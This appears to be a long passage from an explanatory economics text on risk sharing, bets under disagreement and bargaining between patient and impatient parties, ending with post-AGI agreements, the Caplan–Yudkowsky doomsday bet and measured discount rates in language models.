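Spier and Prescott use Brunnermeier and colleagues' approach to measure what happens when litigants bet on a verdict. In the lawsuit described earlier, where the plaintiff expects $90,000 and the defendant $50,000, a contract that pays 50 cents for each dollar awarded leads the two sides to go to trial instead of settling whenever a trial costs them less than $10,000.

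Suppose going to trial costs $8,000. By the two sides' own beliefs, the contract gives them $20,000 in combined expected winnings and imposes risk that they would pay $10,000 to avoid. After legal costs, they seem to gain $2,000 by going to trial. Under any single belief about the award, their combined expected winnings are zero, because one side's winnings are the other's losses. The $10,000 burden of risk and $8,000 in legal costs then leave them $18,000 worse off than if they had settled.

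Spier and Prescott prove that allowing such contracts never raises the settlement rate in their model and can lower it. Letting each litigant trade with outside investors can lower the rate further. If investors expected an award of $80,000, the two sides would go to trial whenever a trial cost them less than $12,500, and the cost of the risk they bore would rise from $10,000 to $12,500.

The contracts help when the case would have gone to trial anyway. If the plaintiff expected $100,000, the two sides would go to an $8,000 trial even without a contingent contract and bear risk worth $40,000. The best contract would cut that to about $15,600. Whether contingent contracts do more good than harm therefore depends on how many trials they cause and how many they only make less risky.

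The available data can't resolve this. Prescott and Spier examined more than 2,700 lawsuits in a New York programme of short jury trials. More than 80% had high-low agreements, and those cases were 11% less likely to settle than the rest. But litigants who already doubt that they will settle have more use for such an agreement, so the agreements may not have caused the difference.

Taxpayers pay for the judges and courtrooms in any extra trials, and jurors give up their time. But a trial can set a precedent that helps people in later disputes, and outside investors can fund a good case that the plaintiff couldn't otherwise afford to bring.

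## Sharing risk between parties who tolerate it differently

The farmer and the insurer agreed on the chance of drought, and both gained from the policy because only the farmer minded the risk. Their deal therefore passes the tests that the pillow bet failed. More often, both parties dislike risk to some degree and have to decide how much each will carry.

### Borch's condition

The Norwegian economist Karl Borch studied this problem among insurance companies that insure one another. His answer depends on *marginal utility*, the extra utility a person gets from one more dollar. With square-root utility, the farmer's marginal utility is 1/600 at an income of $90,000 and 1/200 at $10,000. The uninsured farmer therefore gets three times as much utility from an extra dollar in a drought as in a normal year, while the insurer gets the same utility in both. Both can gain if the farmer pays the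 insurer in normal years and the insurer pays the farmer in droughts.

To find where such trades run out, suppose that A and B will divide some total in each state *s*, meaning each way events could turn out. As with Alice and Bob's robot, a Pareto-optimal plan maximizes a weighted sum of their expected utilities, with weights *k*ᴬ and *k*ᴮ. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability of the state, and let *m*ᴬ(*s*) and *m*ᴮ(*s*) be their marginal utilities in it. Moving a dollar from B to A in that state adds *p*(*s*)*k*ᴬ*m*ᴬ(*s*) to the sum and subtracts *p*(*s*)*k*ᴮ*m*ᴮ(*s*). At the best plan these are equal, or moving some money would improve it. The probability cancels, which leaves

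*m*ᴬ(*s*) ÷ *m*ᴮ(*s*) = *k*ᴮ ÷ *k*ᴬ

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the state, so the ratio of marginal utilities has to be the same in every state, which is Borch's condition. The drought policy meets it because the farmer has $80,000 after the premium in either kind of year and the insurer is risk-neutral. In *A Theory of Insurance Premiums*, Borch (1985) credits his 1962 paper with the explicit proof but adds that earlier work by Kenneth Arrow contained the result.

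If two farmers insure each other, the condition implies that each one's income should depend only on how much the two farms earn together, not on whose field dried up. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) describes the general result that every efficient treaty amounts to pooling the risks and then dividing the total loss.

The condition doesn't determine how well each party does, because every choice of weights gives a different efficient plan. In *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market* (1962), Borch concluded that companies that each take the market price of risk as given won't generally reach an efficient plan, so they have to negotiate. A competitive market does share risk efficiently in models with a separate price for every contingency, such as the one Aase reviews in *Optimal Risk Sharing in Society* (2022).

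### Shares in proportion to risk tolerance

Robert Wilson, who bet against Stiglitz about the pillow, gave a simple sharing rule in *The theory of syndicates* (1968). It applies to people with *constant absolute risk aversion*, who dislike a given gamble equally however rich they are. Their utility from an amount *y* is −e^(−*y*/*T*), where *T* is the risk tolerance used earlier to size bets. If we put the marginal utilities into Borch's condition and take logarithms, *y*ᴬ/*T*ᴬ − *y*ᴮ/*T*ᴮ must be the same in every state. Since the two amounts add up to the total,

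*y*ᴬ = [*T*ᴬ ÷ (*T*ᴬ + *T*ᴮ)] × total + a fixed payment

Each party takes a share of the risk in proportion to its tolerance, and they bargain over the fixed payment.

Suppose A owns a project whose payoff, in thousands of dollars, is normally distributed with an expected value of 300 and a variance of 10,000, so it will typically miss its expected value by about 100. A has a risk tolerance of 50 and B has a tolerance of 450. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, approximates the cost of carrying a small risk as the variance divided by twice the risk tolerance. The formula is exact for a normal payoff and exponential utility.

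| Who carries the risk | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A alone | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B alone | 0 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Half each | 25 | 2.8 | 27.8 |
| A 10%, B 90% | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The variance of a share, and therefore its cost, rises with the square of its size, so a tenth of the project costs A 1 instead of 100. The 10–90 split follows Wilson's rule and gives a joint gain of 90 over leaving the whole project with A. It also costs less in total than giving all the risk to B, whose tolerance is nine times A's. The total cost is 10, the same as for one person with a tolerance of 500. Borch shows that tolerances always add up in this way when people share risk efficiently.

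A would sell 90% of the project for anything above 171, and B would pay up to 261. At a price of 216, each is better off by 45. This gain comes from reducing the burden of facing the risk. The sale doesn't change how much the project pays, so it doesn't create a surplus in every state. If the project pays only 100, B will have spent 216 on a share that brings in 90.

Few combinations of utility functions lead to such simple shares. In one of Borch's examples, the first person has constant absolute risk aversion, and the second has logarithmic utility and a reserve of *c*. Because running out of money would be infinitely bad for the second person, they will never agree to pay more than *c*, and the first must cover the largest losses. The arrangement resembles stop-loss insurance, where the insurer pays all claims above a limit.

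It isn't always obvious how much risk a party should tolerate. Consultants have suggested that a company's tolerance should be about a sixth of the book value of its equity, or a fifth of its market value. Smith argues that these figures are far too low for large companies with diversified shareholders. A shareholder with a personal tolerance of $50,000 who owns a thousandth of a company bears a thousandth of its risk, and would want it to act with a tolerance of $50 million. A manager worried about losing their job may act with a much lower tolerance. Developers could also train an AI system to be risk-averse.

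### Insurance and a bet in one contract

If A and B disagree about the odds, the probabilities no longer cancel. Borch's condition becomes

*m*ᴬ(*s*) ÷ *m*ᴮ(*s*) = (*k*ᴮ ÷ *k*ᴬ) × (*p*ᴮ(*s*) ÷ *p*ᴬ(*s*))

In a state that A thinks likelier than B does, A's marginal utility has to be relatively low, which means that A has to receive more money. Under constant absolute risk aversion, this adds a bet to Wilson's rule:

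[*T*ᴬ*T*ᴮ ÷ (*T*ᴬ + *T*ᴮ)] × ln(*p*ᴬ(*s*) ÷ *p*ᴮ(*s*))

Suppose A expects the project to pay 300 and B expects 280, though they agree on the variance. The formula then raises A's share by nine percentage points, from 10% to 19%. Ten of those 19 points come from the difference in risk tolerance and nine are a bet on the project, but the contract doesn't separate them. If B's estimate were instead 20 higher than A's, A would keep only 1%. If it were more than about 22 higher, A would want a contract that paid A more when the project did badly.

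When each party uses its own belief, the nine-point bet has combined expected winnings of 1.8, and its extra risk costs them 0.9. Under any single belief applied to both parties, the expected winnings cancel out and the 0.9 cost remains. This loss grows with the square of the disagreement. If A expected 300 and B only 200, A would keep 55% and the bet would waste 22.5, a quarter of what they could have gained by sharing the risk.

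According to *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu*, Wilson mainly wanted to know when a group like this can make decisions as one person would, with a single utility function and a single set of probabilities. A and B can decide this way. If A expects the project to pay 300 and B expects 280, they would make joint decisions about it as if they expected 282. B's forecast gets nine times the weight of A's because B can bear more risk, whether or not B knows more about the project.

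Wilson thought that a group whose members have different beliefs can act as one person only if it uses *linear* contracts, in which each member gets a fixed fraction of every extra dollar. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) showed in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* that linear contracts are sufficient but not always necessary. A group does need them if it has to act as one person whatever its members believe.

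### What limits risk sharing

Someone who no longer bears a loss has less reason to prevent it, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Suppose A runs the project and could raise its expected payoff by 50 with extra work, but would do the work only for at least 15. With a 10% share, A would get only 5 of the extra 50 and wouldn't do it. A needs a share of at least 30%, and raising it to 30% increases the total cost of the risk from 10 to 14.4. The larger share is still worthwhile, because the work adds 35 after subtracting 15 for A's effort, which is more than the extra 4.4. Smith cites 1979 research by Steven Shavell and Bengt Holmström, who found that the best pay schemes leave risk-averse managers with some risk for the same reason, even though it can make them more cautious than shareholders would like.

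Correlated losses can ruin an insurer even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose the drought insurer sells 1,000 policies at $10,000 each. It collects $10 million and expects to pay out $8 million. If droughts strike the farms independently, the payout will usually be within about $0.8 million of that figure. If one drought strikes all the farms, the insurer will owe $80 million. Sharing can't remove a loss that everyone suffers together. Aase notes that when a group shares risk efficiently, a fall in its total wealth hurts every member, though not equally, and compares this to the economic effects of a pandemic.

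The insurer in that example couldn't pay, and a farmer who expected this would have valued the policy less. Bolton and Harris (2013), in *The Dynamics of Optimal Risk Sharing*, study two investors who share risk over a long period. A risk-neutral investor who repeatedly carries all the risk, as the standard advice recommends, is certain to go bankrupt eventually, leaving the other with no insurance. The cautious investor should therefore accept only partial cover while the risk-neutral one is relatively poor. Futures exchanges deal with the same danger by making traders keep money in margin accounts.

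In Bolton and Harris's model, the more risk-tolerant of two investors insures the other. Taking on risk threatens the insurer but can also make it richer, because it charges for doing so. If both investors are fairly risk-averse, the price is high enough to build up the insurer's capacity to insure later, so it should take on extra risk. If both are fairly tolerant, the price is too low and it should take on less. The dividing line is a coefficient of 2 on a standard scale of aversion to proportional losses. Studies that Bolton and Harris cite put the median person at about 7 or at 1.62, on opposite sides of that line.

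### Do pairs find the efficient split?

People might fail to share risk efficiently even without any of these obstacles. In a 1997 experiment, three economists at the University of York asked 23 pairs to choose jointly between gambles and agree on how to divide the winnings. All but one pair split the winnings equally in all twelve of their chosen gambles, although two people with different attitudes to risk should both have preferred an unequal split.

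Bone, Hey and Suckling (2000), in *A Simple Risk-Sharing Experiment*, followed this up with 120 students. Each student first divided £20 between the two possible outcomes of a draw, a green ball (a two-thirds chance) or a red ball (one-third). A bold student might put £18 on green and £2 on red, and a cautious one £12 and £8. The computer then paired students who had chosen differently and gave each pair a gamble equal to the sum of their choices, here £30 on green and £10 on red, without telling them where it came from. An equal split would give each student £15 on green and £5 on red, but both would prefer the gambles they had already chosen.

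The researchers varied how hard this split was to find:

| What the pair had to decide | Pairs | Agreed on a split better for both | Split the gamble equally by default or agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal split or the efficient one | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| Any split | 22 | 12 | 4 |
| Any split, and whether to take a certain £20 instead | 23 | 4 | 10 |

The table leaves out three pairs whose partners had made identical choices, and several pairs whose agreement was worse for at least one partner than the equal split. Seven of the pairs with a worse agreement were in the last group. They chose the certain £20 and took £10 each, although the bolder partner in each pair would have preferred an equal share of the gamble.

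Fairness doesn't seem to explain the equal splits. Only two messages in the experiment clearly appealed to equal payments after the draw. Bone and colleagues think choosing between gambles distracted people from dividing them well, and that an equal split was a simple way to settle one part of the problem. The messages give little direct support for this explanation, and the groups were small. But most business negotiations resemble the hardest version of the experiment, because the parties are also deciding what to do together.

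### Bargaining when one side carries the risk

A salary or a fixed purchase price leaves all the risk with one party, who has to be paid for bearing it. In *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014) had 48 students at Maastricht University bargain in pairs over a fixed payment to one of them. The other, the *residual claimant*, would receive whatever remained of a sum that averaged €20. If a pair failed to agree within four minutes, both got nothing. Over ten rounds, the sum ranged from a certain €20 to an even chance of €12 or €28.

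The average agreed payment fell from €10.16 when there was no risk to €8.80 at the highest risk, so the claimants got a premium. But the share of negotiations that failed rose from 4.2% to 18.8%. If failed negotiations count as zero, the claimants' expected earnings were about €9.43 without risk and €9.10 at the highest risk, so the premium didn't make up for the lost deals. The two sides conflicted partly because they disagreed about what was fair. At the highest risk, the students due the fixed payment thought €9.58 was fair on average, while the claimants thought €8.06 was.

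Lucy White predicted that some claimants would benefit from risk, mainly those more risk-averse than their partners. Possible losses make extra money more valuable to them, so they should hold out for better terms. Embrey and colleagues found that the less risk-averse claimants gained instead. Among claimants who reached agreements, risk raised the certainty equivalent of the deal by €0.63 for the less risk-averse and had no clear effect for the others. Their partners couldn't see how much risk a claimant could tolerate and may have paid everyone about the same premium. Risk-averse partners also opened with lower demands and made larger concessions.

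With another 192 students, the researchers let the claimants choose between a safer sum and a riskier one before bargaining. The claimants chose the riskier sum only a third of the time, and the less risk-averse chose it more often. However, 52% took the risk when the choice was between a certain €20 and a risky sum that might also turn out to be €20. With that risky sum, an agreement on €10 could still leave both sides with equal amounts.

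The rules didn't let the two sides divide the risk. A risk-tolerant student due the fixed payment couldn't offer to take on some of a cautious claimant's risk, so the experiment measures the price of a risk that may have fallen on the person less willing to bear it.

### Agreements made before anyone knows who will win

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies advanced AI, applies the logic of insurance to a possible *intelligence explosion*, a period of extremely rapid progress driven by AI. Agreements that share risk must be made while the outcome is still uncertain, just as a house must be insured before lightning strikes it. This counts against the common view that humanity should put off lasting agreements about the world after the explosion until it knows more. The essay considers deals about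 the size of future wealth, about moral questions and about who will control most of the resources. All of these deals require shared uncertainty, but the parties don't have to disagree about the odds.

Suppose Annie and Bob each own half of a total that is equally likely to be 200 or 20. Annie is risk-neutral and Bob has logarithmic utility. If Bob gives Annie 30 when the total is large and she gives him 8 when it is small, her expected wealth rises from 55 to 66, and his certainty equivalent rises from 31.6 to 35.5. Under Borch's condition, Annie would carry even more of the risk, but she has only 10 to give when the total is small.

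Ava and Ben can make a moral deal if they disagree about how much a moral theory matters. Both give the theory a 10% chance of being true, but Ava thinks resources would do 100 times as much good if it is, while Ben values resources equally in both cases. Each will have 50 units whether or not the theory is true. Ben agrees to give Ava his 50 units if it is true, in return for 6 of hers if it is false. His expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4 units, and the expected value of Ava's holdings, by her own measure, rises from 545 to about 1,040. Even in a large market, the 10% chance would limit her improvement to a factor of ten, however important she thought the theory was. They would also need an arbiter, perhaps a future AI model, to decide whether the theory is true.

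The essay's largest case involves the United States and China. Suppose each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead great enough to take almost everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If utility is the base-10 logarithm of resources, winning is worth 4 and losing 0, for an average of 2, the same as the utility of a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to split the resources evenly would guarantee each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much. Together they need only 200 units to match the expected utility of racing, which leaves a gain of 9,800 units to divide.

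This gain shrinks as one side becomes more likely to win, to about 6,000 when that side's chance is 90% and 880 when it is 99%. An even split suits both sides while their chances are between about 8% and 92%, but outside that range the leader would demand more. Forethought shows that the expected gain falls with delay, even though the odds could become more even, because a shift towards certainty reduces the gain by more than an equal shift away from it increases it. The leader might prefer to wait and bargain from a stronger position, but the other side could offer it a larger share to settle early.

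These values depend on how much the powers dislike risk. With the farmer's square-root utility, the same gamble would be worth about 2,550 units to each, and two risk-neutral powers would gain nothing by sharing. The case for sharing is less sensitive to disagreement about the odds. If each side thought it had a 90% chance of winning, each would still accept about 4,000 units. If the powers were equally confident, no division would satisfy both once each put its chance of winning above about 92%.

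Enforcement is a harder problem. No court could hold the two powers to an agreement, and sanctions or a damaged reputation would hardly matter to a country about to gain a decisive advantage. By the essay's figures, a power should break an agreement to split evenly once it is more than about 92% sure that doing so would win it everything. Bob also had a reason to abandon the cake bet once he saw that he had lost, but here the winning side is the one tempted to break the agreement.

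Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow in step, each watching the other and retaliating against small violations before either could gain a decisive lead. Arms-control treaties relied on similar monitoring, but a country might develop the decisive technology in secret. A treaty could also last only 20 years and then be renegotiated, but the stronger side could then demand new terms, and the approaching deadline might restart the race. The powers could instead put AI systems in charge of punishing violations, or jointly build a force strong enough to stop either of them. Each would have to verify that the systems did what the other side claimed. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not.

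A deal can be worth signing even if it might not hold. Suppose one power intends to keep the agreement but fears that the other will break it, leaving the first with 1 unit. With logarithmic utility, the first power should still sign if it thinks the chance of this is below about 46%.

Private parties such as Annie and Bob could go to court, but much of the wealth they would trade doesn't exist yet, so they can't put it in escrow. Common-law courts also generally won't enforce a transfer of income from a contract that nobody has made. Even enforceable deals could be unwise. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, quickly sold theirs for very little. Forethought therefore considers limiting how much of their future resources people can commit, perhaps to 10%,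 and cancelling deals that were clearly ill-judged when the parties made them.

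## Trade between patient and impatient parties

A patient party and an impatient one can both have good reason to want a trade, which was not the case in the Russian voucher sales. Suppose Lena has savings and a discount rate of 5%, while Omar needs money now and has a discount rate of 15%. She lends him $100, and he repays her in a single payment after five years. She needs at least 100 × 1.05⁵ = $128, and he would pay up to 100 × 1.15⁵ = $201, so any repayment in between leaves both better off. A repayment of $160 is worth $125 today to Lena, so she gains $25. It costs Omar the equivalent of $80 today, so he gains $20.

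Lena and Omar can both gain from a loan without either of them being wrong about anything. For a $100 loan, the range of repayments they would both accept widens with time, from $105–$115 after one year to $265–$1,637 after twenty. The range narrows if they can deal with other people. On a five-year loan, Omar wouldn't repay Lena more than $161 if a bank would lend to him at 10%, and Lena would want at least $140 if she could buy bonds that pay 7%.

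These rates change because the more Omar borrows, the less he needs another dollar now and the more he will miss one later. If they stayed the same, he would keep borrowing until he had pledged all his future income. Suppose he and Lena divide $100 every year and both have logarithmic utility. Under an efficient plan, the ratio of her share to his grows by a factor of 1.15/1.05, or 9.5% a year. One such plan gives Omar $75 in the first year, $50 twelve years later and only $3 after fifty years. He values it as much as a steady $59 a year, and she as much as a steady $53.

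### Letting the impatient party go first

Two people who deal with each other repeatedly can make this kind of trade without lending money. Suppose Lena and Omar run a project together every year. Each values their own method at 3 and the other's at 1. They can use one method all year or each method for part of it, but if they can't agree, neither gets anything.

We can compare plans by each person's average yearly payoff, giving later years less weight according to that person's discount rate. If they split every year in the same proportions, their averages add up to 4, so an even split gives each of them 2. If they instead use Omar's method for eight years and Lena's from then on, his average is 1 + 2 × (1 − 1/1.15⁸) = 2.35, and hers is 1 + 2/1.05⁸ = 2.35. Both gain because Omar puts more weight on the early years than Lena does.

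Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, show that two players with different discount rates can usually do better by changing what they do over time than by keeping to a fixed mixture of the outcomes in a single round. Players with the same discount rate can't reach any new combination of average payoffs this way. Fujishige and Chen (2013) add that a longer horizon generally allows larger gains, because the players have more flexibility about when to trade.

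In the repeated laboratory games of *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, players with very different discount rates often found such trades for themselves, with the impatient player getting the higher payoff first and the patient player getting it later. Even a small difference in discount rates helped players coordinate by giving them a way to decide who should go first.

Omar has no reason to abandon the plan in the ninth year, because insisting on his own method would leave him with nothing. If each of them could earn 1.5 a year alone, the plan would still look good to Omar at the start, but he would leave in the ninth year, when it began paying him only 1 a year. More patience wouldn't keep him, because every remaining year would pay him less than he could earn alone. Lehrer and Pauzner prove that many plans that look worthwhile to both players at the start can't be sustained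 in equilibrium, however patient the players are.

A smaller trade could last. They could use his method for five years, then use it for a quarter of each year and hers for the other three quarters. He would get 1.5 a year in the second phase, so he would gain nothing by leaving. His average would be 2.25 and hers 2.18.

The five-year loan has no such protection. Once Omar has spent the $100, repaying Lena only costs him money. Bob wanted to abandon the cake bet only if he lost, but a borrower is tempted to default on every loan, and both sides know in advance when repayment is due. Lena therefore needs a court, collateral or a borrower who will want to borrow again. She could also ask for a larger repayment to cover the risk, but Omar won't agree to more than $201, so they can't make a deal if she puts the chance of default above 37%. Anyone who does their part first in return for a later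 reward takes this risk, including an AI system.

### Who ends up with the capital

In 1928 Frank Ramsey suggested that differences in patience would eventually divide society into people who own capital and people who live on their wages. Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. In his model's steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital, every other household spends exactly what it earns, and the interest rate equals the most patient household's discount rate. At an interest rate of 5%, Lena keeps her capital. Omar would need a return of 15% to save, so he spends his capital until it is gone.

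Mitra and Sorger (2013) prove a stronger result in Ramsey's continuous-time model. The most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time, and the outcome is still efficient. Omar ends up with no capital because he preferred to spend more early on.

As *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* explains, households in the standard model can't borrow against future earnings. Omar keeps his wages only because of this assumption. The efficient plan for dividing $100 a year had no such limit, and it left him with $3.

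The prediction also depends on households that last forever and never change. In Andolfatto and Redekop's (1998) model, some people die in each period and leave their wealth to descendants who may be more or less patient than they were. Patient people are still richer on average, but they don't end up with everything. Bouché and Pakhnin find in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* that less patient people can keep some capital if new households continually arrive with none.

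Mortality also raises a question about fairness. If "Omar" is a family, the people who live on $3 a year are the descendants of those who lived on $75, and they never agreed to the plan. The plan counts as efficient only because the model treats the whole family as one person.

### When impatience is something else

Omar's willingness to repay $201 might have several causes, and how much the loan helps him depends on the cause. Suppose he discounts at 5% a year between any two future dates but also cuts the value of anything that isn't immediate by 30%. Economists call this pattern *present bias*. For $100 today, he would agree to repay up to 128 ÷ 0.7 = $182 in five years. But if someone had offered him the same loan a year in advance, he would have refused to repay more than $128, because both the loan and the repayment would have been in the future.

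At the 5% rate Omar uses for every other comparison, a $160 repayment leaves him $25 worse off, which is the amount Lena gains. Later events can't prove a discount rate false, but Omar's own judgments conflict, since the loan looks good to him only on the day he gets the money. A month's wait between signing and getting the money would help, because Omar would turn down the $160 deal if he were present-biased but still take it if he had a steady 15% rate. The wait would also hurt borrowers who need the money for an emergency.

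Present bias also affects agreements that no court enforces, because a promise that depends on future rewards is harder to keep when those rewards count for less. Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, work out what payoffs present-biased players can sustain.

A borrower may also foresee a change in his discount rate. If Omar is short of money only this year and knows that his rate will then fall to 5%, he should agree to repay at most 100 × 1.15 × 1.05⁴ = $140. He may be better off with a one-year loan.

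Finally, Omar might discount at only 5% but think that each year he has an 8.7% chance of dying and leaving nothing to repay the loan. He would again agree to repay up to $201, because he thinks there is a 37% chance he will never have to. If Lena agreed with him about the risk, she would want at least $201 too, and neither would gain. They can both expect to gain only if she rates his chance of survival higher than he does, in which case the loan is a bet on whether he survives.

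### A bet on the end of the world

The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, made a similar deal in January 2017. Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect after winning. *Betting on bad futures* describes a solution that the economist Garett Jones proposed in 2012, in which the optimist pays first and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives.

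Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that isn't aligned with human values ends the world before 1 January 2030. The world doesn't count as having ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

If we ignore the delay, these are even odds, and the deal favours Yudkowsky if the chance of doom is above 50%. But Caplan has to wait almost 13 years, and doubling his money over that time amounts to a return of 5.5% a year after inflation. With a real discount rate of *r*, the deal breaks even at the chance of doom *p* for which

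100 = (1 − *p*) × 200 ÷ (1 + *r*)¹²·⁹⁵

| Real discount rate | Break-even chance of doom |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

Yudkowsky should want the deal if he puts the chance of doom above the break-even probability for his discount rate, and Caplan should want it if he puts the chance below the break-even probability for his. If both discount at 2%, the deal is only a bet on doom, with Yudkowsky in effect staking $55 to win $100. If Yudkowsky discounts at 8% and Caplan at 2%, both gain even if they are certain the world will survive. Readers therefore can't infer Yudkowsky's beliefs from the terms without knowing how much he values getting money early.

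Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could have doubled his money without Yudkowsky. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but much more likely than doomsday. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the deal differed from any other loan, apart from putting two public figures' predictions on record.

Another reader pointed out that Caplan was also betting that both sides would remember the deal and settle it. If he puts the chance of not being paid at 10%, his expected return falls from 5.5% to 4.6%. Yudkowsky, the pessimist, gets no use out of the $100 before the world ends if he saves it for the repayment, but if he spends it, Caplan has more reason to worry about default.

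Yudkowsky wrote that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view about the odds. He had lost two large bets in 2016, whereas Caplan had never lost one, and Yudkowsky wanted to use that record to help the world survive. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports later paying Greg Colburn $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 if the world survives to the same date. Because less time was left, the same doubling gave Caplan a higher yearly return, so Colburn had to be more pessimistic or more impatient to accept.

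### Does patience help in bargaining?

The difference in discount rates makes a range of repayments possible, but Lena and Omar still have to choose one. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two people take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and each rejection delays the payment. The more patient person minds waiting less, so the other offers them a larger share right away. If a dollar paid next round is worth *a* today to the first proposer and *b* to the other person, the first proposer gets (1 − *b*)/(1 − *ab*) of the total. With one offer a year, Lena would get 76% if she went first and 72% if Omar did.

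Most bargaining experiments have imitated delay by shrinking the sum after each rejection. Manzini (2001), in *Time Preferences*, instead measured people's discount rates and then had them bargain. First-round agreements paid out the next day, and second-round agreements a month later. Those making the first offer knew their partners' measured patience, but it had almost no effect on what they offered. Monetary costs of delay did change how people bargained.

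In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) randomly assigned bargainers different payment delays, so the study did not need to measure patience. They recruited 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, to bargain in pairs over $50. The bargaining took only minutes, but in the main version each rejected offer delayed one partner's eventual payment by a week and the other's by a month, and both knew this. Each rejection also carried a 25% chance of ending the game with nothing for either.

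In their opening proposals, students with the weekly delay asked for an average of 54.1% of the money, and those with the monthly delay asked for 52.1%. The difference was statistically clear but worth only $1, and about half of all proposals were equal splits. The theory may not predict a much larger difference. For people who discount at 15% a year, Rubinstein's formula gives a gap of only 1.5 percentage points, because a few weeks' delay matters much less than the 25% risk of getting nothing.

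When the researchers delayed everyone's payment by an extra week, the advantage largely disappeared, which suggests it depended on the chance of immediate money. In a third version, both partners faced weekly delays, but one would be paid a week late even if they agreed immediately. If people discounted at a steady rate, this extra week wouldn't affect their bargaining power. Yet the students who couldn't get immediate money asked for more than those who could, as if they expected present bias to make their partners settle.

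Kim and colleagues also measured some students' discount rates after the bargaining. As in Manzini's experiment, the rates barely predicted how the students had bargained. A publicly known difference in delay may matter more than a private difference in patience, which a partner can't see or may not think about.

Heggedal and McKay (2024), in *Discounting in finite-time bargaining experiments*, tested larger predicted effects with 300 students in Norway and Denmark:

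| Change to the game | Predicted first offer | Average first offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After a rejection, the responder's money keeps 60% of its value instead of 40% | rises from 40% to 60% | rose from 42% to 45% |
| A rejection delays the responder's payment by a week instead of a month | rises from 84% to 87% | rose from 46% to 50% |
| A third round lets the first proposer make the final offer (payment delays) | falls from 84% to 11% | fell from 46% to 45% |

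The first two changes moved offers in the predicted direction, although only half of the statistical tests detected each effect. The results in the first and third rows fit the theory less well, because it predicted large changes but people stayed close to an equal split.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a 2020 analysis of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices. But patience was not randomly assigned, and buyers who wait may also be more experienced or less eager for the item.

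### Discount rates in language models

If people let AI agents borrow, lend and negotiate for them, how the agents weigh delay will affect the terms. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) has the most careful measurements of this, from 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each model chose for a user between $100 now and a larger amount one month to five years later. The study varied the larger amount, repeated each question 20 times and switched the order of the options in half of the repetitions.

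The choices implied yearly interest rates from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most models were fairly consistent, and the newer ones tended to be more consistent. In tests on six models, adding any of 36 names for the user made little difference. When the researchers specified an interest rate, the models they tested followed it at least 94% of the time.

These rates still can't be taken as pure impatience. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's implied rate was 24.8% for a one-month delay but 9.0% for a five-year delay. In one trial it chose $100 now over $105 in a month, and its explanation included the risk that the payer might default or the user might forget to collect.

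On the five-year questions, GPT-5 mini's implied discount rate was 3.9%. If it and Gemini 3 Pro Preview acted for two users at their implied rates, both would approve a five-year loan of $100 with a repayment between about $122 and $153. But the loan would benefit both users only if the users themselves differed in patience. If both users discounted at 5%, one would lose whatever the other gained.

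Other tests give very different figures. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that GPT's choices implied discount rates of roughly 170% to 220% a year, depending partly on the language of the question. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model tested was more impatient than people are. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more patient than people on a standard 27-question test. At the human comparison group's discount rate, $100 in 30 days was worth about $72 today, whereas at the models' rates it was worth at least $87. Both figures imply far more impatience than the rates in *EconEvals*, so a result from one test is weak evidence of behaviour in another.

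Some small models may have no stable preference to measure. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline that only the first option could meet. It chose the second about half the time, while leading commercial models almost always chose correctly. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found no consistent pattern of discounting in most of the small open models it covers. A model may also give the future little weight because it fails to plan ahead, so *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates discounting and limited planning separately.

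A model may simply be imitating people when it chooses between earlier and later rewards. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces one model's explanation that it had no preference of its own and had estimated when a typical person would switch to the later reward. Such explanations aren't reliable evidence of how a model reached its answer, but this one is consistent with the question, which didn't specify whose patience mattered.

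When a model negotiates for a user, the user can specify how patient it should be. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models acting as buyers and sellers, and told both sides how patient each was. Stated patience accounted for 90% of the variation in how the two sides divided the gains, counting only variation that came from factors the researchers controlled. The students in the human experiments responded much less to differences in delay.

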